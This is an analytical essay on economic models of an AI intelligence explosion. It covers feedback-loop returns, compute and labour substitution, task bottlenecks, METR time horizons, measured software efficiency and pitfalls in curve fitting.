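Cunningham and colleagues compare only the 0.56 with the threshold, because they hold chips fixed. Adding the other loops raises the total but leaves it below 1. Full automation of software research raises the total above 1, although with r at 1 the software loop alone would only just sustain exponential growth. So the papers differ both in the loops they include and in how much automation they assume.

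The papers also cover different periods, since only Cunningham and colleagues ask about the present. Davidson and colleagues warn that growth just above the threshold might take many decades to diverge, so passing it doesn't determine when divergence happens. Their six-year result leaves out bottlenecks, and divergence would take longer if the supply of new chips and factories responded slowly.

### Full automation and fixed inputs

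In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "once models can automate AI research itself, that's enough" to start intense feedback loops. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) quote this in their slides *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* Like Good, Aschenbrenner tacitly assumes that the loop is strong enough, which requires either an r above 1 or other loops that make up the difference. His narrower claim, that millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of progress into far less time, doesn't require a loop that strong. If the 13% threshold is even roughly right, an explosion doesn't require full automation.

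The term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion because writers define it differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. By that definition, recursive self-improvement could begin without any lasting acceleration. As METR notes, other writers use the term for any feedback, or only for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential.

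People can also go wrong by holding fixed something that is growing. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, so it more than triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues hold it fixed on purpose, to find out whether AI could sustain an acceleration without outside help. A sceptic who takes their result as a forecast that progress won't accelerate is tacitly assuming that companies will stop adding chips. Believers make the reverse mistake when they attribute all of a speed-up in progress to self-improvement, even though companies were adding chips and staff at the same time.

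### Narrow research skill and general ability

In a model with a single capability variable, AI improves at everything together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split capability into a narrow kind, which helps improve software, and a broad kind, which helps with everything else of economic value. Only narrow capability is in the feedback loop, because broad capability depends on software efficiency but doesn't affect it. So AI could rapidly get better at AI research without a matching gain in medicine or law.

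Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much it gains from each improvement in efficiency. Suppose the loop total is 1.1, and broad capability at first rises by 1% for each 1% rise in A. If this elasticity falls by 0.2% for every further 1% rise in A, the total for broad capability is only 0.9. By the time A has risen a thousandfold, A's growth rate has doubled, but that of broad capability has halved. However large A becomes, broad capability never rises more than about 148-fold. The elasticity could plausibly fall like this if broad skills need data that better software can't supply.

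Much of METR's evidence from Anthropic concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is better evidence about narrow progress than about broad progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills used in AI research are getting harder to measure, which makes even the evidence about narrow progress less certain. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that narrow progress could quickly become broad if a narrow system discovered how to learn from far less data.

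A core loop of 0.56 is therefore weak evidence against an explosion, because it leaves out growth in chips and may be rising. If it passes 1, the first conclusion is that AI will get better at improving AI software for as long as the loop stays above 1. A prediction of rapid growth in the wider economy needs separate evidence about broad capability.

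## Checking for inputs that cannot be replaced

Suppose an AI research project takes a team ten weeks, with nine spent writing code and analysing results and one spent waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes the nine weeks of work instant, the team can finish ten projects in the time one used to take, but no more, however many AI systems it runs. In general, if a share f of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). This limit is 2 when f is 50%, 10 when f is 90% and 100 when f is 99%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

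A model in which a million times more AI labour produces a million times more research progress ignores this limit. But the limit holds only if the team cannot manage with fewer or shorter training runs and AI never takes over any of the remaining 10%. Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could limit progress in this way: human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. Most of the published argument is about human labour and computing power for experiments.

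### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more of it per researcher.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine computing power for experiments, K, with human and AI labour, L, in a constant-elasticity production function:

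F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Research effort, F, replaces labour in the research equation, so that dA/dt = δ F^λ A^(1−β). If K and L are both 1 today, the weight γ (gamma) is the share of today's research budget spent on computing power.

With K fixed at 1, the effect of increasing L depends on σ. If σ is below 1, the power (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows and F approaches a ceiling of (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)). If σ is 1, the function becomes K^γ L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling, but doubling labour multiplies F by only 2^(1−γ). If σ is above 1, F eventually grows in proportion to labour. The table gives F as a multiple of today's level when γ is one half.

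| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | no ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for an explosion when the stock of chips is fixed and AI can do all the work of human researchers. If σ is above 1, the returns ratio r must exceed 1. If σ equals 1, r(1 − γ) must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if improvements get easier to find. If they did get easier, a fixed human staff could produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

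When σ is below 1, growth can still accelerate for a while, as long as r times the current elasticity of F with respect to labour is above 1. With r = 3, γ = 0.5 and σ = 0.83, acceleration lasts until AI labour has grown 32-fold.

### Evidence from four AI companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected fewer than thirty observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. For every 1% fall in its relative price, the companies raised computing power per employee by about 2.58%, which gives a σ of about 2.58. Their spending shifted towards computing power as it became cheaper, so computing power and labour look like substitutes.

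Whitfill and Wu also tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. The relevant input in this version is research compute divided by training compute. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew so much that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still devoted a larger share of their spending to computing power, which suggests that they couldn't replace the experiments with labour. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the case in the top row of the table.

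The two versions imply opposite interpretations of the same spending because they differ on whether the input that researchers need became cheaper or more expensive. Whitfill and Wu don't settle which is right. They point out that if the first version were correct, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, yet it does. But the first version has better data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

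The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu use a different method. They are wrong to describe the results as qualitatively similar, because 2.58 is above the boundary at 1 and 0.89 is below it. With a standard error of 0.10, the lower estimate is compatible with a true value on either side of 1, so σ is poorly known in the range where it matters most.

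### Counting computing power as a research input

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose estimates of r appeared earlier, also calculated how much the return to research falls once experiments count as an input. They measured growth in logarithmic units, so 1.1 a year means roughly tripling each year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, OpenAI's staff at 0.85 and its spending on computing power at 1.3. They gave two-thirds of the weight to computing power because it accounts for about two-thirds of research spending.

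| Calculation | Growth of research input | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 0.85 | 1.1 / 0.85 = 1.29 |
| Staff and computing power | 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 | 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96 |
| Same, but only labour can grow | 1.15 | 0.96 / 3 = 0.32 |

The arithmetic is correct for σ = 1. The second row corrects the common error of crediting researchers with progress that came partly from their growing supply of chips. The third row applies the condition r(1 − γ) > 1. Ho and Whitfill's guesses for computing power's share run from 0.59 to 0.75, which gives a final return of 0.40 at the low end and 0.23 at the high end. Labour's share would have to be above 0.84 for the return to reach 1.

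They also divide their other estimates of r by three and conclude that all of them fall below 1. That is true of the central values, which drop from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. But the top of the range for language models drops only from 3.21 to 1.07.

Dividing by three assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes this because more efficient training lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If experiments and AI labour both grow in proportion to A, so does F, whatever the value of σ. The return is then 0.96 instead of 0.32, which is too close to 1 to determine from the data whether progress would accelerate.

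A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter. More efficient training also makes frontier models more capable, so an experiment of a given size is no closer to the frontier than before. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the two effects cancel exactly, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays fixed as long as the number of chips does. Forethought answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. It adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress, which is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether experiments need more computing power as frontier models grow.

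### Borrowing σ from manufacturing

Before Whitfill and Wu's work, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing and argued that a software explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Forethought calculates that this σ would cap the pace of software progress at about six times today's, and that the usual range of economic estimates implies caps between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

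Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. The manufacturing estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods are higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around an abundant input, and AI researchers might do that in days or weeks. Developers can also choose a route to better AI that doesn't need large experiments, if there is one.

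For these reasons Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. It also considers a cap below 10 implausible, based partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. But Forethought calculates its caps assuming that γ is one half. If γ is two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill, the cap at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to 7.6. Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

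### Tasks that only people can do

Human labour is the other input that might hold research back. From here on, σ describes how easily more output from one research task can make up for less from another. Writing more code can't make up for having no ideas, so economists usually set this σ below 1.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. They calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, while nothing else changes. Output rises by a factor of

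(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The paper's preferred value for σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in software, which makes up about 2% of US output, would raise total output by less than 1%. Infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work, which the paper puts at a third of the economy, would raise output by about 19% (the paper gives 18%). If σ were 0.75, the same AI would more than triple output.

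"Nothing else changes" means that the people whose work AI took over stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally good at them, the exponent would be 1/(1−σ), and the 19% gain would become 78%. The tenfold speed-up at the start of this section also depends on such a move, because the team spends the nine weeks it saves on further projects. If people move this way and AI does 90% of tasks infinitely well, the whole speeds up tenfold only if tasks can't substitute for each other at all (σ = 0). The speed-up is 27-fold if σ is 0.3 and 100-fold if it is 0.5.

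Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the same reasoning to research over time in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If AI takes over some share of research tasks and then takes over no more, progress speeds up, but long-run growth returns to its old rate. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth stays exponential even with a fixed number of researchers, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If AI takes over every task, their equations reach infinity in finite time.

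When σ is exactly 1, Aghion and colleagues find that partial automation can be enough for a singularity. In one of their examples, AI does half the tasks in production and half in research. The last step of their proof is wrong, but the result still holds. Charles Jones marks the error in an annotated copy and credits Philip Trammell with noticing it and supplying a correct proof.

Aghion and colleagues also point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth hasn't accelerated. They conclude that growth depends less on what we do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

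In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation in US business. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. In the slower scenario, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether AI eventually does every task or permanently leaves 3% to people. Economists therefore could not tell from the next few decades of data whether an explosion lay ahead.

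These simulations use poorly known numbers. For their history of automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in US business have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. That estimate falls to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT gave. The results also depend on σ. Their approximate formula for the strength of the feedback in US business gives 0.98 at σ = 0.3 and 1.3 at σ = 0.5, and the threshold for explosive growth is 1.

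### When the human share keeps shrinking

A σ below 1 does not necessarily rule out an explosion before AI can do everything, because progress in AI may keep reducing the share of tasks left to people. Concluding that it does is the opposite error, since it treats that share as fixed.

Let h be the share of research tasks that only people can do. If AI labour on the other tasks is unlimited, all L human researchers work on the share h, so each of these tasks gets L/h of labour. Putting this into the production function gives the most research that the team can do:

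ceiling = L × h^(−1/(1−σ))

Whenever h halves, the ceiling at least doubles. It exactly doubles at σ = 0 and rises almost sixfold at σ = 0.61. So the ceiling never disappears, but it can rise fast enough that research never reaches it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how fast is fast enough when the chips and the human staff are fixed. He assumes that the human share falls as AI technology improves, h = A^(−μ), and that the AI labour available from each chip rises as A^η. Two upper limits on the growth rate of A follow from the research equation:

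- Research can't exceed the ceiling, so the growth rate is at most a constant times A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β).
- Research can't exceed human and AI labour added together, so for large A the growth rate is at most roughly a constant times A^(λη − β).

If either power of A is negative, growth eventually slows down. Tadepalli proves that if both are positive, growth accelerates until A reaches infinity in finite time, although h never reaches zero. He writes the conditions as two returns, each of which must be above 1:

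efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency returns are the same ratio r, measured for the efficiency of running AI. If they are too low, AI can do more and more tasks, but a nearly fixed amount of AI labour has to be spread across them all. If the capability returns are too low, AI labour accumulates on the tasks it can already do, and human labour limits progress on the rest.

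### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is the growth of efficiency, 0.92 a year in logarithmic units, divided by the growth of research staff, 0.86. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four published estimates: 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. Leaving out the lowest would raise the estimated returns to about 1.26.

His estimate of the capability returns is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He starts from METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task takes people when an AI has a 50% chance of completing it. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. To convert horizons into a share of research work, he fits a curve to how long tasks take people, and finds that each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the work that only people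 could do. With σ at 0.61, the capability condition holds easily, and it would hold even at σ = 0, where the returns would be about 1.35.

The curve is less certain than these figures suggest, because Tadepalli fitted it to 15 tasks that took between four and 18.5 hours, and the model extends it to tasks of any length. If, for reasons unrelated to length, people keep doing some tasks themselves, such as choosing which questions to study, h stops falling and the ceiling becomes fixed.

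Tadepalli combined the uncertainties by drawing 200,000 sets of values from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, so he concludes that efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

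His model leaves out experiments, as he says himself. Counting computing power as a research input, as Ho and Whitfill do, would lower his efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. If better software also didn't reduce the computing power that experiments need, dividing by three, as they do, would lower the figure again, to 0.27. Anyone who applies the 49% to intelligence explosions in general is therefore assuming that experiments never hold research back.

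### Many weak researchers and one strong one

Tadepalli built his model because he objects to the research equation treating all labour as interchangeable. In that equation, a thousand researchers who are each a thousandth as productive as a colleague can replace that colleague exactly. Tadepalli points out that the equation also implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. The duplication parameter λ doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the value of extra labour without distinguishing one kind of labour from another.

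The same assumption allows enough copies of a weak AI system to replace a strong one. Ho and Whitfill doubt this too, saying that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. In Tadepalli's model, an AI that can't do a task contributes nothing to it, however many copies run. But he still lets quantity replace quality within tasks that AI can do. His only defense is that this is more palatable than assuming the same for research as a whole.

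Correcting this error can raise or lower the estimated chance of an explosion. Models that count only copies overstate what a large number of weak systems can do, but they also leave out the gains from better researchers. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every employee at an AI company were as good as the best one instead of the median. Tadepalli's model treats AI that surpasses the best people at a task only as a gain in efficiency, and he notes that it therefore omits an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about what to research.

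### Which conclusions depend on σ

With a fixed stock of chips, whether a software explosion can continue indefinitely depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and experiments. If this σ is below 1, and better software doesn't reduce the compute that the necessary experiments need, an r above 1 isn't enough to sustain the explosion. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, this σ no longer affects the condition for the explosion to continue.

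The early speed-up depends much less on σ. With ten times the labour, research effort in the table is 2.8 times today's at σ = 0.83 and 3.2 times at σ = 1. With a million times the labour, the two results differ by a factor of about forty. Forethought therefore expects computing power to matter mainly in the late stages of an explosion. It tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by a factor of 100,000 or more in under a year.

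The ceiling also stays fixed only while the number of chips does. In the production function, doubling the computing power for experiments doubles the ceiling for any σ below 1. If that computing power grew as fast as the world's AI computing power has recently, the ceiling would more than triple every year.

The value of σ between research tasks affects how much partial automation can achieve, but it has little effect on whether Tadepalli's model produces an explosion. Learning σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs, while learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45%. σ matters so little only because the share of research done by people shrinks forever in his model. If people must always do some fixed share of research, any σ below 1 eventually stops the acceleration, and the exact value of σ determines how far progress gets before then.

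## Choosing a measure of AI progress and fitting a curve to it

Tadepalli's two returns come from measurements of AI software's efficiency and of how long a task AI can complete. Both measures are choices, and so are the curves used to summarise their growth. A different choice can turn an exponential into a straight line, or produce an asymptote when nothing unusual is happening to the AI.

### One chess program on three scales

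Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings. A 400-point lead gives the stronger player 10-to-1 odds of winning, counting a draw as half a win. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year and keeps playing an opponent whose strength never changes.

| Year | Rating relative to the opponent | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 16 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
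| 24 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises in a straight line, the odds double every 2.4 years, and the score follows an S-curve. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so people who report that chess programs have improved only linearly could equally have reported exponential progress.

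Felten based the logarithm in his model on chess ratings without discussing his choice of scale. If each doubling of computing power adds, say, 60 rating points, then the odds of winning rise with the square root of computing power. A model based on odds would therefore contain a power of A instead of a logarithm, and could behave very differently. Chollet makes the same error of leaving an assumption about scale unstated when he describes progress in science as linear.

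Intelligence may have no natural scale, but a model of a feedback loop needs one only to work out how much more research a better AI gets done. If 100 more points on a test always doubles an AI's research output, the modeller should treat every 100-point gain as a doubling, however the test's designers chose to number the scores. Cunningham and colleagues do something like this when they convert points on the capabilities index into percentage gains in research productivity.

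### Which changes of scale preserve a blow-up

Taking logarithms doesn't remove an asymptote. The curve dA/dt = A^1.1, starting at 1, reaches infinity at year 10. Its logarithm is

log A = −10 log(1 − t/10)

This is 6.9 at year 5, 23 at year 9 and 46 at year 9.9. It rises far more slowly than A, but it also passes every finite level before year 10. In general, if each of two measures can grow without limit only when the other does too, a blow-up in one is also a blow-up in the other. Ord calls two such measures similar.

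The exponent p is less stable. If we measure progress by B = A^m instead of A, for some positive m, the equation dA/dt = kA^p becomes

dB/dt = mk B^(1 + (p−1)/m)

The new exponent is above 1 exactly when the old one is, but its distance from 1 is divided by m. Squaring the measure, for example, turns an exponent of 1.1 into 1.05. The blow-up date stays the same because the constant and the starting level change along with the exponent. It's therefore a mistake to take p from a paper that measures one quantity and use it in a model of another, even if both quantities describe the same AI systems.

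On a logarithmic scale, early data from a curve that will blow up can even suggest that progress will fade. Let B = log A for the A^1.1 curve, which reaches infinity in year 10. Then dB/dt = e^(0.1B), and the elasticity of this rate with respect to B is 0.1B, which stays below 1 until A reaches about 22,000. Someone who measured the elasticity before then and applied the usual threshold of 1 would wrongly conclude that progress was going to fade. Ord argues that one can look for the same signature of a blow-up whether or not one takes logarithms. That is correct if the data extend to arbitrarily high levels, but a company's records don't.

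Other changes of scale do remove a blow-up. Suppose an AI fails at 10% of some kind of task, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure is

A = 100/(10 − t)

If an AI's score on a fixed set of tasks rises by one percentage point a month, it goes from 90% to 100% in ten months. Its mean number of tasks per failure, A, is 10 at the start, 20 in month 5, 50 in month 8 and 100 in month 9, and becomes infinite in month 10. This curve satisfies dA/dt = A²/100, so it is an exact hyperbola with p = 2. Engineers routinely measure the mean time between failures, and perfect reliability on a fixed set of tasks is possible and not especially alarming.

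Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole. The first published equations had a singularity there, which physicists later traced to the choice of coordinates. So a modeller who finds an asymptote should check what the AI could do on the date it occurs. Even infinite software efficiency might not let an AI succeed at work that nobody can score automatically, since much recent progress has relied on training with automatic scoring.

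### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon, a measure that appears in many forecasts. It is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which METR predicts that an AI will succeed half the time. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure the length of most of them, it hired skilled professionals to do the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It runs each AI six times on every task and fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of success for tasks of any length. The horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

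The name "time horizon" misleads people about how long the AI works and how reliably it succeeds. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

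Tadepalli used the doubling time since 2023, 131 days, which means growth of about sevenfold a year. That is faster than the long-run trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts that trend at a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025, which is a little less than fourfold growth a year.

The most recent horizons are the least certain, because the best AI systems now complete nearly all the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and its successor, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The successor's 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from almost no progress to a thirteenfold gain. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and in November Kinniment and colleagues described the problem as getting worse.

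The doubling time is much more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the rate of growth doesn't change. The rate would change if the error increased with the length of the task, which could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether it did.

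The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. If an AI's underlying ability improved at a constant pace, its horizon would grow faster in this range and then slow down. The best systems crossed most of the range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the speed-up since 2023 might come from the uneven scale. Anyone fitting an accelerating curve to the horizon should check for this first.

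It's also unclear how well the horizon represents ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and the people timed on them lacked background knowledge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with ones that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, internal work would follow the same exponential about 22 months later. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026, which would mean that the trend itself is wrong for real work. Four months of data from one company are too little to settle the question. METR found similar exponential trends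 in other domains, at different levels, but it measured those on benchmarks too.

An AI's time horizon could become infinite without its ability being unlimited. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, measured in human working time. It then has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 hours. At 0.1% the horizon is about 690 hours, and if the mistakes stop altogether, it is infinite. METR fits a different curve, but its horizon is also infinite if the success rate stays above half at every length. According to Ord, an infinite horizon would only mean that the AI can reliably do the kinds of tasks in the benchmark at any length. It could still be unable to learn on the job, or to do harder tasks of the same length. A longer horizon also doesn't make the AI faster, so an infinite one wouldn't by itself reduce the generation time to zero. Some forecasts,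 including the one behind *AI 2027*, use horizons that reach infinity, but the date when that happens isn't necessarily the date when the AI's ability or speed becomes unlimited.

### Software progress that needs more compute

Researchers measure software efficiency, the A in most of these models, by how much less training compute a new method needs to match an old one. The weakness of this measure is that they usually assume the saving is the same for small and large training runs.

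Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose results Epoch AI describes in detail. They trained a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called an LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. They extrapolated to about 10^23 operations, where the long-run trend for notable AI models stood in 2024–2025, and found a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold from all the improvements they studied. Most of this gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, and the other changes contributed very little.

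Measured efficiency can rise for years after an invention just because companies train larger AI models with it. A model of an intelligence explosion that attributes all the gains to research therefore counts part of the growth in computing power as new ideas. It also holds computing power fixed to test whether AI researchers could sustain the feedback loop alone, and under that assumption the gains from training larger AI models should stop.

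The correction can be large. In Ho and Whitfill's staff-only calculation, efficiency triples each year and r is 1.29. The two experiments above roughly fit a pattern in which the advantage of new software over old grows as training compute to the power 0.4. If that pattern holds and training compute quadruples each year, larger training runs multiply measured efficiency by 4^0.4, or 1.74, every year without any new research. The table shows r with this effect removed, for several rates of measured progress.

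| Measured gain in efficiency per year | r if research produced all of it | r without the part due to larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 3-fold | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.71 | 2.06 |
| 50-fold | 4.60 | 3.95 |

Epoch AI's best guess for progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, so the table covers the plausible range. Many earlier estimates of r used threefold, and Epoch AI expects the higher figure to raise them several-fold. But r is a ratio of growth rates in logarithmic units, so going from threefold to tenfold only multiplies it by 2.1. This error is small, and correcting it still leaves r well above 1 in the table's third row. There is also an unstated assumption that efficiency gains don't depend on scale, which matters more if true progress is near the bottom of the range.

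The evidence for scale dependence is thin, though. None of Gundlach and colleagues' training runs exceeded 10^18 operations, so they extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test better data or post-training, the further training that follows the main run. In the year before Epoch AI's article, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does. If better data matters most, AI researchers might keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's article concludes that a software explosion is less likely than its author had thought, but not impossible. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) agrees that progress could be much slower if training runs couldn't grow, but counts it as evidence against such a slowdown that METR found no approaching bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic's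 computing power was still growing, so this evidence seems fairly weak on that point.

Data can also distort the measure through distillation, the common practice of training a small model on a large one's outputs. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of a language model called BERT while using 3% of the compute. This looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and distillation can't produce a model much better than the best existing one. A self-improvement loop needs gains at the frontier, so a modeller shouldn't count gains from distillation.

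### A hyperbola that appeared to beat an exponential

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a forecaster posted an analysis in which a hyperbola with an asymptote in the near future fitted METR's time horizons better than an exponential did. The total squared errors were 0.21 for the hyperbola and 1.29 for the exponential. The forecaster suggested that people should perhaps expect something like a singularity sooner.

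A reader checked the forecaster's published code and found that it fitted the two curves differently. It fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors on the original scale. This put the exponential at a disadvantage, because it hadn't been fitted to minimise errors on that scale. The reader then fitted each curve to both the horizons and their logarithms.

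| Curve | Error when fitted to the horizons | Error when fitted to their logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 0.21 | 6.9 |
| Exponential | 0.11 | 1.29 |

The exponential does better in both columns. The original result came from comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one. Correcting this derivation error reverses the conclusion. The forecaster agreed and corrected the post.

A curve can be fitted by minimising the squared errors in either the time horizon or its logarithm. Both methods can be reasonable, but they weight the data differently. Suppose the true horizon doubles each year from 1 minute to 128 minutes, and a curve is 20% too high everywhere. Its error is 0.2 minutes at the start and 25.6 minutes at the end. After squaring, the last of the eight points accounts for 75% of the total error, and the last two for 94%. A curve chosen to minimise this total will therefore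 depend mostly on the last few years. On a logarithmic scale, all eight points count equally, which is usually better for a quantity that grows multiplicatively.

The corrected result doesn't show that growth will stay exponential. The reader also tried a double exponential, which looked almost identical over the data and had nearly the same error, but predicts much faster growth later. An S-curve had an even lower error, partly because it has an extra adjustable number, and predicts much slower growth. METR got a similar result with its data up to March 2025, which an exponential fit much better than a hyperbola or a straight line did. METR rejects S-curves because the early part of one looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the curve, but it isn't evidence that growth has no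 ceiling.

### A good fit that failed

Von Foerster and two colleagues fitted their 1960 formula for world population to estimates covering about two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula has an asymptote at 2026.87, which they gave as Friday, 13 November 2026. When that day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive. The table compares the formula with modern United Nations estimates.

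| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

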